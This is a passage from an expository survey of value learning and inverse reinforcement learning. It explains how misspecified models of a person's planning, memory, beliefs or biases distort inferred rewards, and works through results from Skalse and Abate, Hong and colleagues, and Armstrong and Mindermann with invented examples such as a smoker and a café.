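An agent can act against its own values without being tempted, because it may be wrong about the world. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, study agents that plan as well as they can with an internal model that may be false. They want to interpret animals' behavior in neuroscience experiments. Nobody knows the animal's internal model in those experiments, so they tested the method on simulated agents first.

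The agent has to reach a "firefly" that flashes briefly in a virtual world and then disappears. In the simplest version, it moves along a line without seeing where it is, and keeps track of its position by adding up its steps. One parameter of its internal model is how far it thinks each step takes it. If it thinks its steps are twice as long as they are, it will stop about halfway to the firefly. An observer who assumed that it knew the true length of its steps might conclude that it wanted to stop there.

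Daptardar and colleagues trained a policy for a family of internal models, then looked for the model that made the observed movements most likely. They recovered the simulated agents' parameters about as accurately as the limited data allowed. They also closely tracked what one agent believed about its own position and the firefly's at each moment, although the learner never saw those beliefs.

They warn that the problem of inferring both an agent's rewards and its model of the world generally has no unique solution unless the family of models is narrow enough. In their tests, the true agent always belonged to the family, and they note that a good fit to a real animal wouldn't show that the animal belongs to it.

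An agent can also make mistakes even when it knows exactly how the world works. In their talk, Evans and colleagues describe John, who must choose whether to climb a tall peak or a short one. The tall peak is more spectacular but carries a small chance of disaster. John knows the chance, but he judges the climb by imagining a handful of random outcomes. If the chance is 1 percent and he imagines ten outcomes, he will imagine no disaster about 90 percent of the time. If he then climbs the tall peak, a learner that assumes he calculated the risk exactly may overestimate how much he values it.

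In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) give the agent accurate knowledge of how the world works but a bad memory. The agent starts in the hallway of a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and a matching object marks the correct arm at the top. The agent earns a reward only if it ends in the correct arm, and earns more if it gets there sooner. At every step, each of its memories of the object disappears with probability $\theta$.

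Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 11 values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1, so that each agent plans as well as its memory allows. An agent with perfect memory looks once and walks straight to the correct arm. At $\theta=0.4$, a single memory has only a 22 percent chance of lasting three steps, and the agent learns to look at the object several times before it leaves. At $\theta=0.7$, it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At $\theta=1$, it picks an arm at random without looking.

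The learner has to estimate $\theta$ from the agent's actions without seeing what the agent remembers. It keeps a set of guesses about $\theta$ and, for each one, a set of guesses about the agent's current memories. At every step it simulates the forgetting, works out what the agent would believe, and calculates the probability of the observed action. It then gives more weight to the guesses that made the action likely.

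After 100 steps, the estimate of $\theta$ was wrong by 0.009 on average. The error had fallen by 90 percent after 45 steps. In the example that Zhu and colleagues plot, the learner at first had trouble distinguishing the true value of 0.4 from 0.6. The learner was slower and less accurate with noisier agents.

These errors are very small, but the test was easy. The learner knew the maze, the 11 possible values of $\theta$ and the rule for forgetting, which the agents followed exactly. Zhu and colleagues say their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents.

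More importantly for value learning, the learner also knew the reward. The study shows that a learner can infer how forgetful an agent is from its behaviour when the agent's goal is known, but it doesn't test whether a learner could infer both the goal and the forgetfulness. That would be harder, because an agent that can't remember anything picks each arm half the time, and so does an agent that doesn't care which arm it reaches.

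Zhu and colleagues showed that an estimate of $\theta$ is useful to a machine that already knows the goal. They trained an assistant that could remind the agent of what it had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell it what to do. The assistant rarely intervened when agents had good memories, gave reminders to moderately forgetful ones, and gave more direct instructions to agents that would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

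### An agent that is still learning what it likes

All these agents have settled values, even if they forget things or give in to temptation. But a person may have to discover what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries a range of film genres before finding that they like thrillers most. If a recommendation system treats their early choices as settled preferences, it will recommend films from genres they were only trying out.

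Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove theorems and run no experiments. In their setup, an agent learns from the rewards it receives, while an observer sees only the agent's actions and must estimate the rewards after every step. What the observer can learn depends on what it is allowed to assume about the agent.

The weaker assumption is that the agent is "no-regret". Regret is how much the agent loses while it learns, compared with always choosing its best option. A no-regret agent's total regret grows more slowly than the number of choices, so its average regret per choice falls towards zero.

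With such an agent, the observer can find a good action simply by always guessing that the agent's latest choice is its favourite. If each choice has a reward between 0 and 1, a machine that acts on these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the agent does.

But the observer may not be able to learn the rewards themselves. Suppose there are three films and the agent watches the first one every time. Its rewards might be (1, 0, 0) or (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The agent loses nothing in either case, so it counts as no-regret in both. Because it behaves the same way in both cases, any estimate of the rewards must be far from at least one of the two possibilities, however much data the observer has. If the first film were no longer available, the observer couldn't tell whether the second was worth a ticket costing 0.2.

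The agent in this proof is a strange learner because it never tries the other films. If it did, how quickly it gave them up might reveal something about them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that the no-regret assumption doesn't guarantee that a learner will provide this information.

The stronger assumption is that the agent chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using its current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the true values. The observer can then count how often the agent has taken each action and work out which rewards would make a Boltzmann agent choose with those frequencies. The count includes the agent's early, uninformed choices, but they matter less as the record grows.

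Suppose an agent with $\beta=1$ truly values thrillers at 1 and comedies at 0. For the first 100 evenings it doesn't know its rewards, so it picks each genre half the time. After that it knows them and picks thrillers 73 percent of the time. On average, its overall choice frequencies imply a reward gap of 0.47 after 200 evenings, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, including for agents that move between states. If the agent's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error falls towards zero. But their upper limit on the observer's error is larger when the agent rarely takes some action, just as a Boltzmann agent that seldom errs reveals its rewards very slowly.

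The result also depends on the agent eventually learning its own preferences. In their talk, Evans and colleagues describe a short-sighted agent that ignores the value of any information it would gain after a certain time. Such an agent might keep going to a restaurant it knows and never find out that it would prefer the one next door. In that case, neither its estimates nor those of an observer who counted its visits would approach the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave models of learners with bounded rationality to future work.

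## How far a wrong model of the agent distorts the inferred values

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent values a café at 3 and a donut shop at 2. The donut shop is next door and the café is one step further away. The agent is short-sighted and halves the value of anything one step later, so the café counts for only 1.5. If the agent is otherwise Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=4$, it goes to the donut shop 88 percent of the time.

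A learner that is given the correct $\beta$ but doesn't model the discounting will infer from these choices that the donut is worth 0.5 more than the café, when it is worth 1 less. More data shrinks the standard error, from about 0.08 after 100 choices to about 0.008 after 10,000, but the estimate stays at 0.5. A machine that acted on this estimate and could bring the agent either snack immediately would bring the donut, and the agent would lose 1 each time.

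A partly correct model does better. Suppose the learner knows that the donut is worth 2 and assumes that the agent multiplies the café's value by some factor. The true factor is 0.5.

| Assumed factor | Inferred value of the café |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 |

The estimate improves steadily, and the learner ranks the café first as soon as the assumed factor is below 0.75. It would be reassuring if the estimate always improved this steadily, because nobody will ever have an exact model of a person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward function, but that the problem may be practically insurmountable if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward.

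### What a learner can misread

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans list three things besides discounting that a learner can get wrong about an agent: its available actions, its information, and its long-term plans.

If a learner wrongly assumes that an agent could have done something, it may infer that the agent strongly prefers not to do it. It may also be unclear what counts as an action. In one example, someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. A learner that treats the blow as a choice is making an assumption about the pilot's mental processes, which it can't check because it never observes them.

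Their example of a wrong assumption about what a person knows is someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink. Similarly, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting might infer that someone who keeps forgetting their password enjoys resetting it.

False beliefs can also mislead a learner when people compare short clips of behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. They prefer a path to the left edge of a grid because they wrongly believe the robot will reappear on the right, near the treasure. A learner that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes the person knows this too, may infer a large reward at the left edge.

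Marklund and Van Roy solve this by scoring each path by its rewards plus the person's own estimate of what will follow, and learning both. Two paths that end on the same square have the same estimate, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards. They prove that this recovers the person's goals even if the person is wrong about the world, provided the person judges each path by a consistent picture of how it would continue. But the method needs comparisons between paths, which a record of what someone did doesn't contain.

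Long-term plans can lead to wrong inferences partly because the record of an agent's behavior may end too early. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinator like the one who promised to comment on a friend's paper, but this one did the work on the last of nine days. After six days of waiting, a learner that assumed noisy but otherwise optimal planning inferred with very high confidence that the agent cared less about the task than about avoiding the work. When the agent then did the work, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned almost to its starting value. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never reached that level of confidence.

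Even a complete record of someone's behavior may not reveal their values if the learner is optimized only to predict actions. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 percent of the days correctly, while a model that correctly represents the goal but gets two days wrong predicts only 98 percent.

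Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the right model should predict the details of someone's behavior more accurately, because the way a person works would reveal their goal. They think this is reasonable but point out that the same expectation has failed before. Language models built on the tree structures linguists use to describe sentences predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a plain sequence.

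### Options the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studied mistakes about which options a person was choosing between. In one example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. The cheaper pack has more peanuts, but a shopper only notices the expensive one because its packaging is flashy. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

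The robot's confidence can grow quickly. Suppose it believes that the shopper values one pack at 1 more than the other, starts with even odds on which one, and assumes Boltzmann choice with $\beta=1$. After five purchases of the expensive pack, it is 99 percent sure that the shopper prefers that pack, although the purchases contain no information about which pack the shopper prefers.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through 20-by-20 grids containing lava. The simulated person chose the best route from one set, while the learner assumed they had chosen from another. Regret here is the loss compared with a learner that knew the correct set, so negative regret means the wrong assumption helped. There were 24 cases of each kind.

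| Could the person choose the best route? | Routes the learner assumed were available | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's, plus others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's, plus others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's, plus others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the person's, plus others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind, so most of these mistakes didn't matter. The first two means mirror each other because the person picks the best route from either set if it is in both. Swapping the two sets therefore turns any harm into an equal benefit, and Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if both directions are equally likely. They may not be equally likely with real people, since a shopper seems more likely to overlook something on the shelf than to consider something the robot has missed.

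One case, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of the high mean in the last row. Such cases arise when the person's choice is the worst of all the options in the learner's model. For example, a person who can only take long routes through lava picks the one with slightly less lava. The learner's model also includes shorter routes with less lava, so it infers that the person likes both long walks and lava.

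Assuming too many options can also make the learner infer the wrong values, although Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer than assuming too few, since it makes the last kind of mistake less likely. The robot in the peanut example assumes too many options, and it infers the opposite of the truth because the shopper saw only one pack. Freedman and colleagues also tested a simulated person who only considered routes that ended at the goal, although a better route avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The learner's set of routes was again larger than the person's, and the regret was 0.67.

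### When a better model guarantees a better estimate

Hong and colleagues asked whether the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the model of the person. They score the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. For the model, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single state is

$$D=\sum_a \pi^*(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

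Here $\pi^*(a)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$, and $\tilde\pi(a)$ is the probability the learner's model assigns to that action for someone with the same rewards. $D$ is zero if the two agree, and it is large if the person often takes actions to which the model assigns a low probability. In the café example, the model assigns a 2 percent probability to choosing the donut for someone with the agent's true values. The agent chooses it 88 percent of the time, so $D$ is about 3.2.

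This gives two distances. The worst-case distance is the largest $D$ over all states and reward functions. The weighted distance is the average $D$ over the states the person visits, using only the person's true reward function.

Their first theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. It shows that for any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose worst-case distance from the model is as small as you like, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest error possible.

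For example, suppose a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. They prefer low numbers, except that they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. If the learner's only data is a single choice of 1, it infers that the person prefers high numbers. The interval can be so narrow that the person almost never chooses from it, which keeps the distance small. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter in practice, because the overvaluation has to affect exactly the actions in the data. That seems right, since someone who rarely chooses from the interval is very unlikely to produce a large data set of only such choices.

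Their second theorem requires both the person's policy and the learner's model to be strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least some constant $c$. The expected error then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\bar D$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the estimate, $\theta^*$ is the truth and $\bar D$ is the weighted distance. If a better model halves $\bar D$, it also halves the limit on the error.

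The reason is easiest to see with unlimited data. The learner picks the parameters that fit the behaviour best, and the true parameters fit worse than these by at most $\bar D$. Log-concavity makes the fit worsen by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance from the best-fitting parameters, so the squared distance to the true parameters is at most $2\bar D/c$.

The assumption rules out actions that become less attractive as a reward rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example in a 3-by-3 grid, where going up is best if $\theta$ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could have either a low or a high $\theta$, so a small error in the model might move the estimate from one to the other.

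Even when the assumption holds, the limit can be too loose to be useful. If the café's value could be anything from 1.5 to 3, the largest $c$ that holds for both the agent and the learner's model is about 0.027, and the theorem limits the squared error to about 240. The actual squared error is 2.25, the largest this range allows.

Hong and colleagues also limit the distance itself for a person who discounts too heavily:

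$$\bar D\le\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

$|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ are the discount factors of the model and the person. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500. In the café example, a badly wrong model had a distance of only 3.2. The theorem shows that better models lower the limit, but we need experiments to find out how large the errors usually are.

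### Tests in grids and a landing game

The first experiments used three 8-by-4 grids. Reaching the goal was worth 3, and the learner had to infer this value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. A closer stopping point was worth 1, and lava trapped the agent with a reward of 0. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. Some agents underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and stopped early. Hong and colleagues computed the agents' behaviour exactly, so chance variation in the data did not affect the results.

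They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 10,000 observed actions. One group of simulated players misjudged how much the engines would accelerate the craft, and another hadn't finished learning to play. In both the grids and the game, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the distance between the player and the learner's model of the player.

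For the last experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing a simpler version of the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to account properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers had set the task, so they knew the true reward, which is usually unknown in tests on people.

The learner started with a model of a near-optimal player. The researchers gradually mixed in the policy that imitated the real players. As the share of human behaviour in the model increased, the error in the inferred position fell, and small errors in the model never led to a very bad estimate.

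This is encouraging, but steady improvement was more likely in this test than it would be in practice, because each step moved the model directly towards the policy that had generated the data. A psychologist improving a model of people might correct one bias but leave another that had cancelled it out, so the estimate could get worse before it got better.

Each of these experiments also had only one unknown number, within a narrow range, so the squared error could not exceed 4 in the grids or 1 in the game. A reward function with many unknown parts gives a learner more ways to explain the same behaviour, including more wrong ones.

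### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead consider every possible reward function and ask which errors in the model are guaranteed to be harmless. They use two standards of harmlessness. The weaker one requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

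They apply these standards to three common models of the agent, assuming unlimited data. The three are the optimal model, the Boltzmann model and the maximum causal entropy model, in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions random.

| Learner's model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
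| Boltzmann | Any, if the agent still takes the best actions most often in every state | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as the agent takes every action at least some of the time and takes the best action more often than any other. The café agent fails the second condition because it chooses the donut 88 percent of the time. The smoker who wants to quit but smokes on most evenings fails it too.

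A wrong $\beta$ is harmless because it only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same positive number, which never changes how policies rank.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities by either standard. In 2022, Skalse and Abate assumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct reward function, and left the question for later work.

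### Small errors with large effects

Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) found no such guarantee. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they measure how differently two reward functions rank all the available policies, using a distance called STARC. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

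They reject the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use, because it can be tiny even when two reward functions lead to opposite choices. Suppose one agent values a café 0.01 more than a donut shop, and another values it 0.01 less. The squared distance between their values for the café is only 0.0004, but the agents rank the two places in opposite order.

By their measure, any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward about as far from the truth as an unrelated one. A loan shows how this can happen (again with invented numbers). An agent that takes the loan receives 90.5 now and repays 100 at the next step. Its discount factor is 0.90, so it values the loan at $90.5-0.90\times100=0.5$. With $\beta=4$, it accepts 88 percent of the time.

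Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.91, and the learner assumes that the agent uses it. The learner knows about the repayment and infers that the loan is worth 0.5 overall, but it is actually worth $90.5-91=-0.5$, so a machine that arranged the loan would harm the agent. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor has changed the sign of the inferred value. If the agent received 900.5 and had to repay 1,000, an error of 0.001 would be enough to change the sign.

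Skalse and Abate's proof relies on the same kind of cancellation. If a state gives a reward of 90 on arrival and a penalty of 100 on departure, an agent with a discount factor of 0.90 behaves as if neither existed. Researchers call this potential shaping. These rewards and penalties cancel only at that discount factor, so they can be very large without affecting the agent's behaviour, but dominate the result when someone uses a slightly different discount factor.

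The same thing can happen with probabilities. A bet that wins or loses 100 with equal chance is worth nothing on average. If the agent thinks the chance of winning is 51 percent, it values the bet at 2. A learner that doesn't know about this mistake may infer that the agent enjoys betting.

These results are consistent with Hong and colleagues' theorem. Its limit on the error for discounting grows with the largest reward, so it allows large errors when the payments are large. Hong and colleagues can be more optimistic because they assume that the best-fitting reward function is unique, rely on log-concavity, and look at the average error for one true reward function. Skalse and Abate object that uniqueness fails in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether log-concavity usually holds. Skalse and Abate also use a much stricter standard, under which a single pair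 of reward functions can be enough to break a guarantee.

They also prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. For example, with $\beta=4$, the two agents that differ over the café by 0.01 go there 51 and 49 percent of the time, so a slight error could make a learner confuse them. The result seems less worrying than it first appears, because the preferences being confused are so close.

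But confusing them would reduce either agent's reward by only 0.01 per visit. STARC doesn't measure the size of this loss because it treats a reward function and any positive multiple of it as equivalent. The result matters more if the learner doesn't know $\beta$. An agent that chooses almost at random may be nearly indifferent, or it may care a great deal but be distracted, and in the second case reversing its preferences would cause a large loss.

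Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this is a worst-case analysis and ruling out some reward functions might restore a guarantee. In the loan example, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the estimate by 1 percent of the repayment. If the learner knew that no delayed reward was larger than 10, the estimate could be wrong by at most 0.1. However, this works only if the true reward function satisfies the restriction, and people make decisions with large delayed costs and benefits, such as taking out a mortgage or training for a career.

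A test that uses only small immediate rewards could therefore make a learner look much more robust than it is. An experimenter can check for this by giving the toy human choices in which large gains and losses nearly cancel, then changing its discount factor slightly.

A later paper, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), offers a guarantee that allows for errors in the model of the expert. Its learner chooses to watch the expert in the environments that would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. The paper gives an upper bound on the loss when a machine uses the inferred reward in other environments. If the model is wrong, for example because it assumes the wrong $\beta$, the bound increases in proportion to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

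That is reassuring for a skilled driver or robot operator whose mistakes lose little reward, but less helpful for the smoker, whose choices fall far short of optimal. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a known limit on the size of the weights. This rules out the unlimited rewards that Skalse and Abate's proofs can use.

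## Testing a learner that must infer the bias as well as the values

If a wrong model of the planner can distort the inferred values this badly, an obvious remedy is to have the learner infer the planner too. Evans and colleagues' learner did this, but it considered only a short list of biases that the researchers had chosen. People also have biases that nobody has described yet, so ideally a learner could infer any planner from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible, however much behaviour the learner sees, and argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

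### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the environment and the agent's complete policy $\pi$, so it can already predict everything the agent will do. It only has to split the policy into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R)=\pi$. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The one-step proof uses the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. This planner is absurd as psychology, but it predicts the agent perfectly, so no observation can rule it out.

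A two-state example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Each day a smoker is either well or ill, and either smokes or abstains. Smoking always makes the smoker ill the next day, and abstaining always makes the smoker well. The smoker's true discount factor is 0.9, but the planner uses 0.1, so the smoker smokes when well and abstains when ill. The table gives five explanations of this behaviour and the reward each assigns to each action.

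| Explanation | Planner | Well, smoke | Well, abstain | Ill, smoke | Ill, abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Plans ahead with $\gamma=0.1$ | 0.2 | 0 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Indifferent | Follows the observed policy whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sign-flipped | Plans ahead with $\gamma=0.1$ for the lowest total | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

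Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. In the indifferent pair, the smoker wants nothing and just behaves this way. In the greedy pair, the smoker is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. In the anti-greedy pair, the smoker dislikes everything they do and does it because they always pick the worst option.

All five explanations predict the same actions, but a machine that controlled the smoker's choices and planned with $\gamma=0.9$ would act on them very differently. With the true rewards, it would make the smoker abstain every day. With the greedy pair's rewards, it would leave the smoker's behaviour unchanged, and a smoker who starts out healthy would lose 2.7 in total discounted reward. With the sign-flipped rewards, it would make the smoker smoke every day and stay ill, a loss of 8.8, which is the worst possible result.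 With the indifferent pair's rewards, it would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

The anti-greedy pair's rewards make the machine reverse the observed behaviour, so that the smoker abstains when well and smokes when ill. A smoker who starts out well then stays well and loses nothing, but one who starts out ill stays ill permanently and loses 9.2. An experimenter who tested the machine only on smokers who start out well would find no loss.

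A cautious policy can't guarantee low regret. For any policy, the regret under a reward function $R$ and the regret under $-R$ add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for $R$, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more. Leaving the smoker alone, for example, has a regret of 2.7 under the true rewards and 6.1 under the flipped ones, for a total of 8.8. Both reward functions fit the behaviour, so the behaviour doesn't show which one applies. Armstrong and Mindermann take this limit on regret from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on agents that receive corrupted rewards.

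### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and ask whether the true pair is simpler than the degenerate ones.

A program that produces any compatible pair can produce the policy in one more step, by applying the planner to the reward function. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, the greedy pair needs a reward function that checks whether an action is the one the policy would take, and a planner that loops through the actions to find the one with the highest reward. So all three degenerate pairs are close to being the simplest explanations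 available.

But explanations that are close in complexity can still differ greatly in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability. If the true pair were the simplest way to produce the policy, and a degenerate pair were 100 bits longer, the learner would favour the true pair by a factor of about $10^{30}$. The argument therefore also depends on the true pair being clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture.

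Armstrong and Mindermann's main reason is that the true pair contains information the policy lacks. The pair implies how far each of a person's choices falls short of the best one, and in people those shortfalls are complicated. In a study they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The greedy and indifferent pairs contain no such detail, because under them the person never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour despite a very long search.

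This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it. The true pair is complex, but a complete human policy is enormously complex too, so the pair may not be the more complex of the two. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour used goals and a flawed planner, simplicity would favour that division. It seems more likely that a brain's workings don't divide so neatly, in which case we have no reason to expect the shortest program to contain the pair we want.

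A toy human, by contrast, divides neatly into a planner and rewards, because the experimenter wrote it that way. In the two-state example the policy is only two choices, so the degenerate pairs are very simple. But across thousands of mazes, a short planner and a list of rewards may well be the most compact description of a toy human's behaviour. A learner that relied on simplicity could then avoid the degenerate pairs with the toy human and still choose them with a real person.

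### Flipping the signs

Even when a toy human has a short planner, the learner can't rule out the sign-flipped pair. If $(p,R)$ fits the behaviour, then so does $(-p,-R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that behaves the same way given $-R$ as $p$ does given $R$. In the smoker's program, this means replacing "max" with "min" and changing the signs of four numbers, which leaves the program about the same length. Any tiny difference in length depends on the programming language, not on the smoker.

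Ordinary false beliefs can have a similar effect to a tendency to seek out what one hates. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, although Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same action.

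We could learn more by watching Alice when she knows what Bob holds. If she folds every time she is sure to lose, most people would conclude that she wants the money, but they would be assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows, which is false under the sign-flipped planner.

### How formal the argument is

The length of a program depends on the language, and a language could use the single character "0" for the true pair. For any two languages, the difference in complexity is bounded by a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that build the degenerate pairs add at most $c$ bits, where $c$ seems intuitively low enough. The proof is sound once someone has chosen $c$, but they don't calculate $c$ for any actual language.

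They also call the pair we want the learner to find "reasonable", meaning that it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They can't define this precisely, since a precise definition would probably solve the problem by itself.

A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, raised related objections to a draft. One was that very many explanations may lie within $c$ bits of the simplest, so being among them means little if $c$ is large. The reviewer also thought the draft merely assumed that information about bias is complex even for someone who knows the policy, but was convinced by the reply. Another reviewer objected that the paper reported no experiments with people and that existing methods perform well enough despite the ambiguity. The last point is fair for narrow tasks where people do nearly as well as possible, but not for the smoker.

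Other definitions of simplicity also fail to rule out degenerate pairs. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the indifferent pair, because it runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs remain too if the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because a learner can mix degenerate pairs. For example, it could treat the smoker as indifferent on ill days and greedy on good ones.

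### What prediction can't reveal

All five explanations of the smoker would perfectly predict any behaviour held back from the learner. A new environment gives more information, because a planner that only stores the old policy has no policy for it. But the sign-flipped pair makes the same predictions as the true pair in every environment, because the two minus signs always cancel.

With a toy human, the experimenter can see the error immediately. They specified that an ill day is worse than a good one, so a learner that infers the opposite has failed, however well it predicts the toy human's behavior. This is probably the best reason to test such learners on toy humans before real people.

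*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives an example in which several explanations of a person's behaviour are plausible for a human. Someone bids for milk or dark chocolate in an auction whose rules make it best to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. They bid more after hearing a high number. This may be anchoring bias, or they may enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. The seller also describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark as "sour". If the bidder offers £2 for milk and £1 for dark (invented prices), they may prefer milk, or they may prefer dark by the same margin, with the pleasant word adding £1 to one bid and the unpleasant word taking £1 off the other. Armstrong lists six combinations of preference and bias that all produce the same bids.

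One experiment meant to separate a bias from a preference for matching the number would let the bidder choose which number to hear. Someone who enjoyed matching it would ask for a low one, and so pay less, while someone who was only biased might pick their own valuation, or any number at all. Armstrong argues that another reward function can always explain the new choice, such as a liking for announcing one's true valuation when asked. We dismiss that as far-fetched because we already assume that people want money and that the announced number doesn't matter to them. The experiment is still useful to anyone who shares those assumptions, but a learner that starts without them can't get them from the result.

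### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested how well a learner could infer both an agent's biases and its rewards with as few assumptions as possible. They first assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't exclude the sign-flipped pair, so the learner also either knows the agent's rewards in some of the tasks or assumes that the agent is close to optimal.

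Each task was a random 14-by-14 grid with walls and seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. The agents could move in four directions or stay put, and sometimes slipped sideways. Six agents always took the action that looked best to them: an optimal agent, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted agent, one that overestimated how likely a move was to go as intended, and one that underestimated it. The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise.

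Shah and colleagues represented an unknown planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate ten rounds of the Bellman update. One can improve its predictions of an agent's moves by making small adjustments to the network when the rewards are known, or to the rewards when the network is fixed.

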